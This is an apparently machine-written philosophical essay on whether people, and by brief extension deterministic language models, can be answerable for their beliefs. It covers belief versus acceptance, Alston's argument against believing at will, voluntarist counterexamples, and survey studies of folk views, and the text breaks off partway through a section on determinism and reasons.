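# Can Deterministic Systems Be Held to Standards of Justification and Honesty?

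## What does it mean to be answerable for a belief?

People judge beliefs much as they judge actions. They call a belief reasonable or careless, ask the believer why she holds it, and sometimes resent her for it. A believer is answerable for a belief when it is appropriate to ask for her reasons and to criticize her if they are bad. Philosophers disagree about what a believer must be able to do before such requests are fair. People seldom choose their beliefs the way they choose to open a door, and if the world is deterministic, the distant past had already settled what everyone would believe. Both points raise doubts about whether people are answerable for their beliefs. The same doubts arise for language models, which are computer programs that produce text and can be run so that the same input always yields the same output.

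### Three jurors

Suppose three jurors sit through the same burglary trial, and all come to believe the defendant is guilty. The careful juror believes it because of the fingerprint on the window frame and the stolen goods in the defendant's flat. The prejudiced juror made up her mind when the defendant gave his address, because she thinks people from his part of town are thieves, and she hardly listened after that. The third juror believes it because of a brain lesion, and nothing anyone said in court would have changed that belief.

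If the defendant did commit the burglary, all three believe something true, but only the careful juror's belief is justified. A belief can be true by luck, because its truth depends on how the world is, while its justification depends on what the belief rests on. If the police planted the fingerprint and the goods, the careful juror's belief is false but still justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief explains that the traditional analysis, which Edmund Gettier criticised in 1963, defines knowledge as justified true belief. On that analysis, the prejudiced juror does not know that the man is guilty, even when she is right.

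All three jurors heard the evidence, so all three have good reasons available to them, but only the careful juror believes because of those reasons. Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone actually holds it.

### Belief and acceptance

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Many philosophers add that belief, unlike desire, is held to a standard of truth, so a person who believes something false has made a mistake. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter says that beliefs form more or less automatically in response to the evidence a person meets, which makes them a usable guide to the world.

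Acceptance is acting and reasoning as if something were true, whether or not one believes it. Soter's example is a defence lawyer who accepts her client's innocence while she tries the case, although the evidence has convinced her he is guilty. She can drop that premise at brunch with friends. Bratman (1992) made this dependence on context central in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, arguing that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one setting and not in another. He also described belief without acceptance. Someone about to climb a ladder may be quite sure it is stable and still refuse to take that for granted until she has checked.

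Courts often ask jurors for acceptance. When a judge tells a jury to disregard an inadmissible confession, a juror can try to leave the confession out of her reasoning and vote on the rest of the evidence, but she cannot stop believing that the man confessed just because the judge told her to. Even leaving the confession out of her reasoning may be too hard. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* (Cope, 1988) reported two studies in which jurors were willing to disregard such evidence but unable to do so. If the finding is right, a belief can still influence the reasoning of someone who has sincerely decided to set it aside.

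In *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?* (1991), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen applied the distinction between belief and acceptance to the courts. In his later book on the distinction, he held that acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, while belief is involuntary and comes in degrees. A verdict of "guilty" looks like acceptance on both counts, so responsibility for the vote is responsibility for something a juror does and raises no special puzzle. Responsibility for the belief behind the vote is harder to explain. Some philosophers think that people can believe at will in certain cases, such as when the evidence is ambiguous. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most contemporary authors reject direct control over belief, the ability to form a belief just by deciding to, and several of them suspect that the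 supposed examples of believing at will are really examples of acceptance.

### Two ideas of justification

Philosophers have explained justification in two broad ways. The first treats it as a matter of duty. A juror, for example, has a duty to attend to the testimony, weigh it fairly and ignore anything irrelevant to the charge. Her belief is justified if she holds it without violating such a duty or deserving blame. Philosophers call this the deontological conception, from the Greek word for duty.

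On the second, a belief is judged by how good its basis is. Evidentialists ask whether the believer's evidence supports it. Reliabilists ask whether it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. These tests can give different results. A juror whose hunches about guilt had been right nineteen times in twenty, but who didn't know this, would have a reliable process and no evidence she could point to.

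On both conceptions, the careful juror's belief is justified and the prejudiced juror's is not. They differ on the juror with the lesion. Her conviction has no support in the evidence as she treats it, and brain damage is no guide to who committed a burglary, so her belief is plainly unjustified on the second conception. It is much less clear what duty she violated, since she could no more drop the conviction by deciding to than lower her own temperature. If justification is only freedom from fault, her belief seems to be justified, which is hard to accept. William Alston argued more generally against the deontological conception, on the ground that nobody controls belief well enough for such duties to apply.

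### Assessment, answerability and blame

To assess a belief or statement is to judge whether it meets a standard, not whether anyone is at fault. Things without minds can fail standards too. A broken thermometer that reads 30 degrees on a freezing morning is inaccurate and unreliable. A repairman may find that a corroded sensor caused the reading. But the thermometer has no grounds for its reading, so it would be absurd to reproach it for having poor ones.

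The same distinction applies within a single person. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, pointed out that "Why are you so short?" can at most request an explanation, since nobody can sensibly demand that a person justify her height or her heartbeat. But a person's beliefs generally reflect what she takes to be a reason for what, and on Smith's view this makes her answerable for them, meaning that she is open, in principle, to demands for justification. She can be answerable even if nobody present has the right to ask, and even if she never reflected on her reasons or has forgotten them. It is enough that she had such reasons and that others could reasonably expect her to defend them.

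Blame goes beyond criticism to include resentment, sanctions and the withdrawal of trust. The three verdicts apply to the jurors and the thermometer as follows.

| | Assessment | Answerability | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful juror | Justified | Yes | No |
| Prejudiced juror | Unjustified | Yes | Yes, unless something excuses her |
| Juror with the lesion | Unsupported | Not for this belief | No |
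| Broken thermometer | Inaccurate | No | No |

The careful juror is answerable for her belief even though she has done nothing wrong. We can ask for her reasons without accusing her, and she has a good reply. The prejudiced juror may protest that she has nothing against people from that part of town. Smith considered a similar person, who sincerely professes egalitarian views yet finds herself treating another person's race as a reason not to trust him. Smith argued that it still makes sense to demand justification from her, because the beliefs a person avows do not determine what she in fact treats as a reason.

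Whether to blame the prejudiced juror is a separate question. Gary Watson, whose work shaped much of this debate, allowed that blame should perhaps soften toward someone whose squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for the standards in question. If this juror heard only contempt for the defendant's neighbours throughout her childhood, Watson might criticise her reasons harshly but resent her less.

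Watson's terms "excuse" and "exemption" help with the juror who has the lesion. Others can still demand better of someone with an excuse, but she shows that she did not fall short this time as it seemed. That demand does not make sense, at least for now, for someone with an exemption. The distinction draws on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts his view that we take an "objective attitude" toward exempt people and see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". A court would replace this juror and send her to a doctor. Her exemption covers only one belief, and she is as answerable as anyone for her views on the weather or the judge. If asked to justify the exempt belief, she might cite the fingerprint. But her belief does not rest on the fingerprint, and she would keep it even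 if the police were proved to have planted the print.

*Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on Watson, stresses that anyone who holds another person answerable must be ready to listen to the answer. On this view, a person's capacities matter when she is asked to answer as well as when she acted. A juror who reasoned badly at the trial and has since developed severe dementia had reasons then, but she can no longer give or defend them.

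### Attributability and accountability

In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Watson distinguishes attributability from accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it expresses her values. She is accountable for it when others may demand that she behave differently and respond adversely if she does not. His example of attributability without accountability is a friend who betrays her ideals by taking a dull, secure job. Others may call the choice cowardly, but in many such cases it is not their business and she owes nobody an apology.

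David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), the article Smith was replying to. On his account, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns her judgment, and accountability concerns her regard for other people. He later argued in *Responsibility From the Margins* that each kind requires its own capacities, which would explain why people with dementia, depression or psychopathy can seem responsible in some ways and not in others.

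Smith denied that there are three kinds of responsibility. She and Shoemaker disagreed about a man who fears spiders but sincerely says they are not dangerous. Shoemaker held that the man's irrationality reflects on him, but that he cannot answer for it because he makes no judgment in favour of being irrational. Smith replied that the man is answerable for the fear and for the belief, and that his irrationality consists in holding both, so there is nothing further to answer for. This seems right about the spider case. Smith had more difficulty with Shoemaker's other case, a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Smith thought the mother's love rested on reasons from her history with her son, but admitted seeing no way to settle the disagreement rationally.

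Luvisotto's *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* argues for a separate notion of attributability for beliefs. Its example is the Marquis de Norpois, a diplomat in Proust, who believes that it would be unseemly to put a certain question to a count. His hosts find him trite and rather endearing. He may have excellent evidence for his belief, and no one is entitled to demand that he give it up, but the hosts' judgment reflects on his values in a way that a remark about his height would not. The prejudiced juror's belief also displays her values, but it rests on a bad judgment about evidence and shows too little regard for a man whose liberty depends on her. Asking her to defend that judgment treats her as answerable in Smith's sense, while blaming her, with the demands and sanctions that blame involves, is closer to holding her accountable in Watson's sense.

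### Determinism and the ability to believe

Determinism is the thesis that the state of a system at one time, together with the laws or rules that govern it, fixes every later state. If determinism is true of the world, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that free will and moral responsibility are possible even if determinism is true. Hobbes and Hume, for example, distinguished the general necessity that determinism involves from particular constraints, such as threats and chains, that stop people from acting as they choose. Incompatibilists disagree. Some of them, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), think that people have free will and conclude that determinism is false. Others, including Spinoza, accepted determinism and rejected the idea of moral responsibility.

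Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument gives the incompatibilist's reason. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. The argument applies equally to beliefs. In a deterministic world, the past fixed the careful juror's belief as firmly as the lesion fixed the third juror's. If the third juror is exempt because she could not have believed otherwise, then everyone is exempt, including the prejudiced juror.

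Strawson thought this was wrong about what exempts people. He argued that people are exempt when, for example, they live in a world of delusion or do not know what they are doing, and determinism would not show that such things are true of everybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have replied that determinism might instead show that normal people are incapacitated in a way that matters. Deciding between these views requires knowing which incapacity matters.

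Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that one is obliged to do only what one is able to do. If the prejudiced juror ought to have waited for the evidence before making up her mind, she must have been able to wait. But the principle requires only the ability to do as one ought, so it does not imply that the careful juror, who did believe as she ought, was also able to believe badly.

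Accounts of answerability differ in how much ability they require. The most demanding requires the ability to believe otherwise, that is, to have held a different attitude. *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism* (2025) argues that people have this ability because they can deceive themselves and can also monitor and correct their own thinking. If van Inwagen is right about what "able" means, no one in a deterministic world has this ability, so on this account even the careful juror is not answerable for her well-founded belief.

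A weaker candidate is the ability to conform, that is, to believe as the standard requires, whether or not one could also have violated it. Susan Wolf set a similar condition on responsibility for action, requiring that the agent be able to form her values in the light of what is true and good. The careful juror has the ability to conform, since she exercised it, and the juror with the lesion lacks it on the question of the defendant's guilt. The prejudiced juror is harder to classify, because we would need to know whether she was capable of responding to the evidence and failed to, or whether her prejudice made her unable to respond.

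The last possibility is that answerability requires no ability at all. Luvisotto names Robert Adams and David Owens among those who deny that responsibility for belief requires control. Pamela Hieronymi doesn't go that far, but she ties answerability to the believer's having settled a question for herself and doesn't require voluntary control. If answerability requires no ability, the prejudiced juror is answerable even if she could never have shed her prejudice, because her belief expresses what she counts as a reason. The juror with the lesion is still not answerable, because her conviction doesn't express what she counts as a reason.

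## Does justification require control over what one believes?

In *The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification* (1988), William Alston argued that justification is not a matter of duty. If he was right, the careful juror's belief may still be justified, but not because she did her duty in holding it. His argument has four steps:

1. A person can have a duty to believe something only if she has an effective choice about whether to believe it.
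2. People do not have an effective choice about what they believe.
3. So nobody has a duty to believe anything.
4. The deontological conception explains justification in terms of such duties, so it is mistaken.

The premise that duties require an effective choice is stronger than the principle that "ought" implies "can". A choice about whether to believe something includes the ability not to believe it, so anyone who thinks duties require only the ability to conform will reject the premise. Richard Feldman rejects it for a different reason. He compares believers with teachers, who ought to explain things clearly even if they are bad at it. Compatibilists such as Matthias Steup agree that duties require freedom, but think a belief formed in response to evidence is free even if the person could not have formed any other. The debate about believing at will mostly concerns Alston's other premise,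 that people lack an effective choice about what they believe.

### Four kinds of control

Alston distinguished four kinds of control over belief and argued that none gives people the control that duties to believe would require. Several of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Kind of control | Example outside belief | Example with belief | Alston's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
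| Basic voluntary control | Picturing a pink elephant | Believing something just by deciding to | Nobody has it |
| Non-basic immediate control | Turning on a light | Opening a book to learn the first word on page 3 | People lack it over what they believe |
| Long-range voluntary control | Training for a marathon | Choosing what to read in the hope of coming to believe something | Too unreliable |
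| Indirect influence | Cycling to work to save money, and getting fitter | Visiting relatives with different politics, and changing one's own views | People have it, but it is too weak |

To show that people lack basic control over their beliefs, Alston asked his readers to try to believe, at that moment, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. If they needed a reason to try, they could imagine being offered $500,000,000 to believe it. They could say the words or sign a declaration to get the money, but they still would not believe the claim. Alston thought we cannot start believing something by deciding to, just as we cannot secrete gastric juices by deciding to.

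That example concerns something obviously false, and Alston thought we have no more control over believing obvious truths. When he looked out of his window and saw rain, he could not help believing that it was raining. Where the truth is less obvious, people sometimes say that they chose what to believe. According to Alston, they either mistakenly think they had a choice or have only accepted the proposition as a basis for action.

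Someone can settle what she believes about the first word on page 3 of a book by opening it, but she controls only whether she has a belief about the word, not which word she finds. Feldman described an exception, in which he can make himself believe that the lights in his office are off by switching them off. This works because he controls the fact itself, whereas a juror cannot change who committed the burglary.

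Long-range control of belief takes more time and fails more often. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God, but could not, to attend mass and take holy water. Someone could follow his advice for years and remain an unbeliever. In *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, Alston compared belief with blood pressure, which people can also affect over time. He thought it would be ridiculous to require or permit someone to have a certain blood pressure at a certain moment. Requiring a belief at a certain moment sounds less absurd, he thought, only because people still half assume that they control their beliefs.

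Alston accepted that people influence their beliefs indirectly, through the habits they form and the evidence they look for. Rik Peels, who defends Alston against several critics, thinks this influence is enough for responsibility. On his account, a person believes responsibly if she controlled the factors that influenced her belief and either met her intellectual obligations or had an excuse for not meeting them.

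Responsibility in Peels's sense is different from justification. Suppose another juror sleeps through an alibi witness's testimony and concludes from everything else she heard that the defendant is guilty. She failed in her duty to listen, but the evidence she has may strongly support her conclusion. A juror who listened to every word and did her best with a difficult statistical argument might still misunderstand it. She would be blameless, but her belief would be poorly supported. So although people clearly can fulfil or neglect duties about inquiry, the deontological conception cannot use those duties to explain justification.

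### Does the nature of belief rule out believing at will?

Alston's case against basic control depends on introspection, and philosophers have introspected with different results. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, claimed that anyone honest about his own experience finds he cannot command himself to assent to one side of an open question. Descartes also appealed to experience, but concluded that we are free to withhold assent from anything not completely certain. Many involuntarists, who deny that people can believe at will, prefer an argument about what belief is.

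Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Deciding to Believe* (1973). Suppose Anna's brother is missing and she can make herself believe, at will, that he is alive. She could acquire this belief whether he was alive or dead, and Williams thought she would know this. But believing that he is alive means taking it to be true that he is. If Anna knew she could produce this state regardless of the truth, she could not seriously regard it as a belief about what had happened to him. Williams concluded that believing at will is impossible for any believer. He contrasted it with blushing at will, which people cannot do but can imagine doing.

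Barbara Winters objected in 1979 that Anna might have this ability without knowing it. Anna could then form the belief at will and never find herself holding a belief she took to be false. Winters defended the weaker principle that nobody can think of herself as believing something while also thinking that her belief arose and persists in a way unconnected with its truth.

Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), imagined a community, the Credamites, whose members satisfy that principle and still believe at will. They can sometimes will themselves to believe something for which they have inconclusive evidence, and they immediately forget having done so. If Anna were a Credamite, she might will herself to believe that her brother was alive and then suppose that a letter she received last month had convinced her. Bennett nevertheless thought that human belief was involuntary. He tried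 several explanations of why and was satisfied with none of them.

Dion Scott-Kakures (1994) offered an argument that would count against the Credamites. Someone raising her arm can monitor and guide the movement. But when someone wills herself to believe what she does not yet believe, nothing in her old view of the world supports the change, and afterwards the belief is part of how she sees things. Scott-Kakures thought that nobody could guide such a change, so it could not be a basic action like raising an arm. Dana Radcliffe replied that a person need not regard a belief as unjustified merely because she does not hold it yet.

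Pamela Hieronymi (2006) gives a version of the conceptual argument that does not depend on what people know about their own abilities. She calls an activity voluntary if a person can do it immediately for practical reasons. Some reasons for a belief bear on whether it is true, as a treaty of independence bears on whether the United States is a colony, while others bear only on whether the belief would be good to have, as the $500,000,000 does. Anyone who finds the treaty convincing thereby believes that the country is independent, but someone who finds the money convincing has concluded only that it would be good to believe that the country is a colony. To believe this at will, she would have to settle whether it is true for reasons that she herself does not think bear on its truth, and Hieronymi argues that this is impossible.

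Kieran Setiya objected in 2008 that the argument also implies that people cannot voluntarily intend to form a belief. Hieronymi accepted this implication as correct. Someone who intends to do something has settled the question of whether to do it, and a prize for merely having the intention does not bear on that question. So intentions also seem to be involuntary in Hieronymi's sense, yet people are responsible for their intentions if they are responsible for anything. Even if belief cannot be voluntary, it does not follow that belief is too far outside our control for duties to apply, as Alston concluded. Conor McHugh models freedom of belief on freedom of intention, and thinks it is appropriate to talk about what people ought to believe even though beliefs are not voluntary in the way actions are.

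The starting point of these arguments is also open to some doubt. *Why Can't We Believe What We Want* notes that most epistemologists who reject believing at will rely on Williams's idea that belief aims at truth, but disagree about what this means. Some take it to mean that people who deliberate intend to believe only what is true. Nishi Shah pointed out that having a fixed aim does not generally make something unfree, since nobody can lie without aiming to deceive, yet people lie freely. This answers the claim that belief is unfree just because it has an aim, but not Hieronymi's argument, which concerns the reasons for which people can believe.

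### Cases in which the evidence leaves room

Voluntarists can agree with Alston about the British colony, because they claim only that people can choose some of their beliefs. Their best examples involve evidence that is good but inconclusive. Carl Ginet (2001) described a juror who decides to believe that the defendant is guilty, a poker player who decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing, and a driver who, fifty miles from home, decides to believe that she locked the front door. The driver also has a practical reason to stop wondering, since otherwise she would have to turn round and check.

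Ewa Odoj, in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, doubts that Ginet's driver forms a belief. Perhaps she only decides to act as if the door were locked. She would drive on in either case, so her driving on does not settle the question. But if a neighbour phoned to ask whether the house was secure, a driver who believed she had locked up would say yes, while one who had only decided to stop worrying might ask the neighbour to try the handle. We can easily imagine Ginet's driver giving either answer, so the example does not show by itself that people can choose beliefs.

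Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* (2019), gave a more precise account of when such a choice might arise. When a road sign is so far away that it looks like a blur, you should have no opinion about what it says. From two feet away, you should believe that it says "Exit 15". Your evidence improves a little with each step toward the sign, and Roeber thinks that at some point it supports believing and withholding belief equally well. He calls this an equipollent case and argues that nothing then prevents you from believing at will.

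Holcot and Feldman both denied that people can choose what to believe when the evidence is balanced. Feldman gave the example of whether it was snowing in Rochester, where he said it snows about half the time in winter. Without looking outside, he could not get himself to believe either that it was snowing or that it was not. But his evidence was balanced between snow and no snow, which is a good reason to have no opinion. The walker's evidence already favours "Exit 15" and is balanced between believing it and waiting for a better look, so Feldman's failure does not show that the walker would fail.

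Kurt Sylvan has argued that the two attitudes are never both rational. Roeber replied that this would make beliefs formed at will irrational but not impossible, since the walker only needs to think that both attitudes are open to her. Hieronymi's argument is a more serious threat. The walker may settle on "Exit 15" because she is tired of squinting, but her tiredness has no bearing on what the sign says. A voluntarist could answer that she believes it because of what she sees, and that tiredness only explains why she stopped looking. McHugh similarly thinks that practical considerations can motivate a belief when the evidence permits but doesn't compel it. It isn't clear that this amounts to believing at will, since it may just be an ordinary case of making up one's mind, with practical considerations influencing when one does it.

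Brian Weatherson (2008) argued that people have a choice in what they believe, using more familiar cases of failing to stop and think. Mark sees a carton in the fridge and concludes that there is orange juice, but a housemate has put back an empty carton. Mark scolds himself for not thinking of this, since it happens often. Later, his football team, Geelong, is eight goals behind with fifteen minutes left, and he refuses to go to the cinema in case they recover. When his housemates laugh at him, he sees that a recovery is unrealistic and comes to believe that Geelong will lose. Mark could have taken the possibility of an empty carton more seriously, and the possibility of a recovery less seriously. Weatherson concluded that Mark's beliefs were voluntary, and that most beliefs people reach by inference are voluntary in the same way.

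Danny Frederick (2013) went further and claimed that people have voluntary control over every belief they are aware of. He thought that evidence is never decisive, so a person can always raise a doubt, even a gratuitous one, and give up her belief. She can then dismiss the doubt and believe again. Hume's experience suggests that this is harder than it sounds, since he admitted that he could not keep up his doubts about everyday beliefs once he left his study. Anthony Booth argues that people are no more able to suspend judgment at will than to believe at will. Even if Frederick is right, doubting and ceasing to doubt would only let someone drop and recover beliefs she was already inclined to hold, so she still could not earn the $500,000,000.

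The clearest examples of voluntary belief are strange. Peels imagined a Dr. Transparent, who reads minds perfectly and promises you $10 if you come to believe within a minute that you will receive $10. Forming the belief makes it true, so the money gives you a reason to want a belief that will also be correct.

Andrew Reisner (2013) described a similar machine, which displays a number calculated from Alice's belief about what the number will be. If she believes it will be *n*, the machine displays *n*/2 + 1 when *n* is zero or more, and *n*/2 − 1 when *n* is negative. If she expects 10, for example, it displays 6 and she is wrong. Her belief is correct only if it equals the number displayed, which happens when *n* is 2 or −2. Reisner argued that she will know the answer whichever of these she believes. So someone who aims to believe only what is true can still have a choice about what to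 believe, at least when the belief helps to make itself true.

### How many beliefs do these cases cover?

Even if all these examples work, a defender of the deontological conception needs them to cover every belief that can be justified or unjustified. Cases like Dr. Transparent's almost never occur, and equipollent cases must be fairly rare, since they require evidence that is good enough for belief but no better. The careful juror's case is not equipollent. If the fingerprint and the stolen goods leave her no real option but to believe that the defendant is guilty, then by Alston's standard she has no duty to believe it, and her belief could not be justified in the deontological sense. Yet the belief of Ginet's juror, who has weaker evidence and could go either way, could be. The deontological conception would therefore exclude the beliefs with the best support, which an account of justification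 should not do.

Perceptual beliefs create the same difficulty. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) described a person who sees that the lights are on and spontaneously believes it. They thought this belief is clearly justified whether or not she could acquire, lose or modify the process that produced it. Weatherson conceded that perceptual beliefs are involuntary.

Some voluntarists respond by counting more cases as ones in which the evidence leaves a choice. Others, including Weatherson, accept that people are responsible for fewer beliefs than we usually suppose. The second response is reasonable for blame, since we don't blame people for seeing that the lights are on. It doesn't help with justification, because the belief about the lights is still justified. Frederick could say that the person is free to doubt what she sees, but it would be odd if her justification depended on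 her ability to entertain a pointless doubt.

Salmieri and Bayer (2009), in *How We Choose our Beliefs*, argue that Alston wrongly assumed that choosing a belief means choosing to assent to a particular proposition. On their view, someone can choose a belief under another description, as when a juror chooses to work out who committed the burglary without choosing which answer she will reach. This fits the careful juror well, because her effort to follow the evidence produced her belief. It also makes sense of the complaint that the prejudiced juror should have waited. But a person who glances up and notices that the lights are on need not have chosen to work out anything.

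The voluntarists' cases show only that people often have some choice about whether to consider another possibility before making up their minds, and that it can be fair to criticise them for haste. But many beliefs are justified without any such choice, so justification in general cannot require this kind of voluntary control. Anyone who still wants to understand justification in terms of duty must either reject Alston's demand for an effective choice or explain why forming a belief in response to evidence already meets it.

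### Do people think that beliefs can be chosen?

Bennett claimed that most people who consider the idea of voluntary belief find it incoherent or absurd. In *Choosing and Refusing*, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) ran seven online experiments in the United States to test whether people outside philosophy agree. In the first, 350 participants each read a story about Mrs. Platters, a governor's chief of staff. In one version, the governor says that anyone who stays in his administration must believe that a certain bill will pass, and Mrs. Platters chooses to believe it. Other versions replaced belief with one of nine other states, such as knowledge, desire or intention.

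Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They tended to agree that Mrs. Platters can choose to believe that the bill will pass (average 5.58, the highest for any of the ten states). They were less sure that she now believes it because she chose to, and the average for that statement was not significantly above the neutral point of 4. In a second experiment, Mrs. Platters chose to believe that humans would discover intelligent extraterrestrials during her lifetime. Participants tended to agree both that she can choose to believe this (average 6.0) and that she believes it because she chose to (average 4.97), and both averages were significantly above neutral.

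In another experiment, 213 people read about Malcolm, who has planned a party in the park and checks the forecast. When the chance of rain was only 5% and Malcolm chose to believe that it would rain, participants mostly agreed that he believed it, with an average rating of 5.63. When the chance was 95% and he refused to believe it, average agreement that he believed it would rain was 2.54. His announcement affected the ratings much more than the forecast did. Participants were more hesitant when Malcolm refused to believe in rain that seemed to be hitting his own window sill, with an average of 3.94, almost exactly neutral, compared with 2.48 when he refused to believe a weather report.

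Turri and his colleagues also checked whether participants really meant belief. In one story, a man named Eric hears a stirring speech and chooses, right then, to believe that "we can do the impossible". Participants agreed that he immediately believes this; their average rating was 5.74. When another group could tick any of several words to describe Eric, including "accepts" and "imagines", 57 of 60 ticked "believes". When the story said instead that he chose to *accept* the claim, 41 of 61 still ticked "believes".

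Turri and colleagues concluded that conceptual arguments against voluntary belief fail, and that some human beliefs are probably voluntary. The results count against Bennett's claim about what most people find absurd, but the rest of the conclusion is harder to support. Participants rated stories about people who announced their choices, so the ratings show what participants were willing to say about Malcolm, not whether anyone can do what he claimed to do. Eric's case has a further problem because the speech "deeply impresses" him, and being impressed by a speaker is an ordinary way to become convinced.

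The evidence about willpower is weaker than Turri and his colleagues suggested. They reported that people think a strong-willed person is better able to choose her beliefs. When 30% of the legislature supported the bill, the averages were 5.51 for a strong-willed Mrs. Platters and 4.77 for a weak-willed one, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .054). With 70% support, the difference was smaller and further from significance (p = .111).

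Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt's *Are we pre-theoretically committed to doxastic voluntarism?* (2023) reports their own experiments and challenges the assumption that participants mean the same thing by "chosen" as philosophers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their participants tended to call a belief chosen even when the person had obviously acquired it indirectly. Someone who spends a year reading only one side of an argument might count as having chosen her opinion, and Alston would not object to that. Nottelmann and his colleagues argue that surveys cannot settle a dispute about a refined concept that the participants may not have. If they are right, surveys cannot support the involuntarists either, and Bennett should not have relied on what most people find absurd.

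In seven studies reported in *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2020) found that people think others are more able than they themselves are to change their beliefs voluntarily. This held whether or not the others agreed with them, and for both strangers and people they were close to. According to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020), participants tended to fall back on general ideas about other people, such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything." Cusimano told PsyPost that the feeling of having little control over one's beliefs is probably closer to the truth, though he did not think psychologists had settled the matter.

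The difference matters for interpreting the Mrs. Platters results because those participants were judging someone else. People know more about their own evidence than about a stranger's, and may notice that it leaves them little choice about what to believe. But they may also overlook some of the control they have, especially over what they pay attention to, so their lower estimates of their own control aren't necessarily more accurate.

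In *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (2024), Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues try to explain why people sometimes think that others can choose their beliefs and sometimes think that they cannot. They propose that people see reasoning as a process that someone can start but whose result she cannot override. On this view, Mrs. Platters could decide to think about the bill, but if all her evidence suggested that it would fail, thinking about it would not lead her to believe that it would pass. To believe that, she would have to avoid thinking about the evidence or forget some of it. The researchers report that six experiments support this account. The account is close to what Weatherson says about Mark, and it leaves room for people to influence their beliefs by managing what they think about.

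### Self-deception and self-monitoring

Odoj's proposal is about this sort of influence. She notes that evidentialism requires sufficient evidence but does not say how much is sufficient. A person who wants to learn as many truths as possible will settle for less evidence than one who wants above all to avoid errors. Odoj calls the balance a person strikes between these aims a doxastic strategy.

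She illustrates the idea with four fathers who hear on the news that chicken may be dangerous for young children. All four normally trust the media.

- **Christopher** has no special interest in the matter. He believes the reports and says that the family should stop giving chicken to their child.
- **Andrew** has a severely autistic child who eats only pasta with chicken. He wants to check serious sources before he makes up his mind.
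- **Thomas** is a vegetarian who dislikes having to prepare chicken. He believes the reports at once.
- **Gregory** dislikes cooking and relies on a quick chicken dish. He says the reports are probably nonsense and wants to wait for serious scientific evidence.

Odoj thinks that Christopher and Andrew reason properly. Andrew's circumstances give him a practical reason to demand stronger evidence, but he still wants to find out whether chicken is dangerous. Thomas and Gregory set their standards to get the answers they prefer, which Odoj calls doxastic self-deception. They cannot do this openly. If Gregory admitted to himself that he was asking for more evidence only because he dislikes cooking, he could hardly go on treating his doubts as a response to the reports.

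This hidden influence does not look much like freedom, since freedom seems to involve conscious control. Odoj therefore adds metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. Gregory could ask himself why he is suddenly so strict about evidence, notice his motive and correct his standard. That is why Odoj thinks people can believe otherwise. How responsible they are for their beliefs depends on how developed their metacognition is, so a young child is less responsible than an adult, or perhaps not responsible at all.

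The proposal covers many more beliefs than Roeber's does, because people set standards of evidence whenever they make up their minds about something. It also describes the prejudiced juror well, since she settled for almost no evidence of guilt and would surely have demanded more for a defendant from her own street. It is less certain that she could have corrected herself. Gregory has to examine his motives to discover that he is biased, but his bias makes examining them seem unnecessary. If nothing prompts him to reflect, it is not obvious that he can do so in the sense Odoj needs.

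Alston could also accept nearly everything in Odoj's account. When Gregory examines his motives, he voluntarily changes how he treats the evidence, which then changes his belief. Alston calls this indirect influence, and he always allowed it. Odoj places the duty in the regulation of belief and says that her account concerns responsibility, not justification. Thomas, for example, can be at fault for believing the reports so readily, but an evidentialist about justification will give him and Christopher the same verdict, because they have the same evidence and believe the same thing.

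## Does determinism undermine the justification of every belief?

People who cannot choose their beliefs can still manage their thinking, for example by looking for another source or asking themselves why they have suddenly become so strict about evidence. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fixed those efforts as well. Some philosophers have concluded that nobody in a deterministic world could be justified in believing anything, including determinism.

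The charge goes back to Epicurus, around 300 BC. In a surviving fragment, he says that a man who believes everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because on his own view the denial happens by necessity too. Robert Lockie (2018) defended this idea at book length in *Free will and epistemology*. A year later, the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy published several replies in a special issue, also titled *Free Will and Epistemology*.

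Elzein and Pernu (2019) point out in *To Be Able To, or To Be Able Not To?* that Epicurus does not explain why an argument someone makes by necessity could not be a good one. Suppose the careful juror reminds a doubtful colleague about the fingerprint. Even if the past made her reminder and his doubt inevitable, the fingerprint is still just as good evidence. An opponent of determinism has to show either that inevitable beliefs are not held for reasons, or that nobody can do her duty in holding them.

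### Causes and reasons

In 1972, Karl Popper argued that if physical determinism is true, purely physical conditions explain everything people think, so anyone who supposes that the force of an argument persuaded her is deceiving herself. In *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?*, Chevarie-Cossette (2019) partly agrees. He accepts that nobody would believe anything rationally if people formed beliefs because of natural events *rather than* for reasons. He therefore warns free will sceptics, who deny that people have the control needed for moral responsibility, not to rest their case on the claim that people form beliefs this way.

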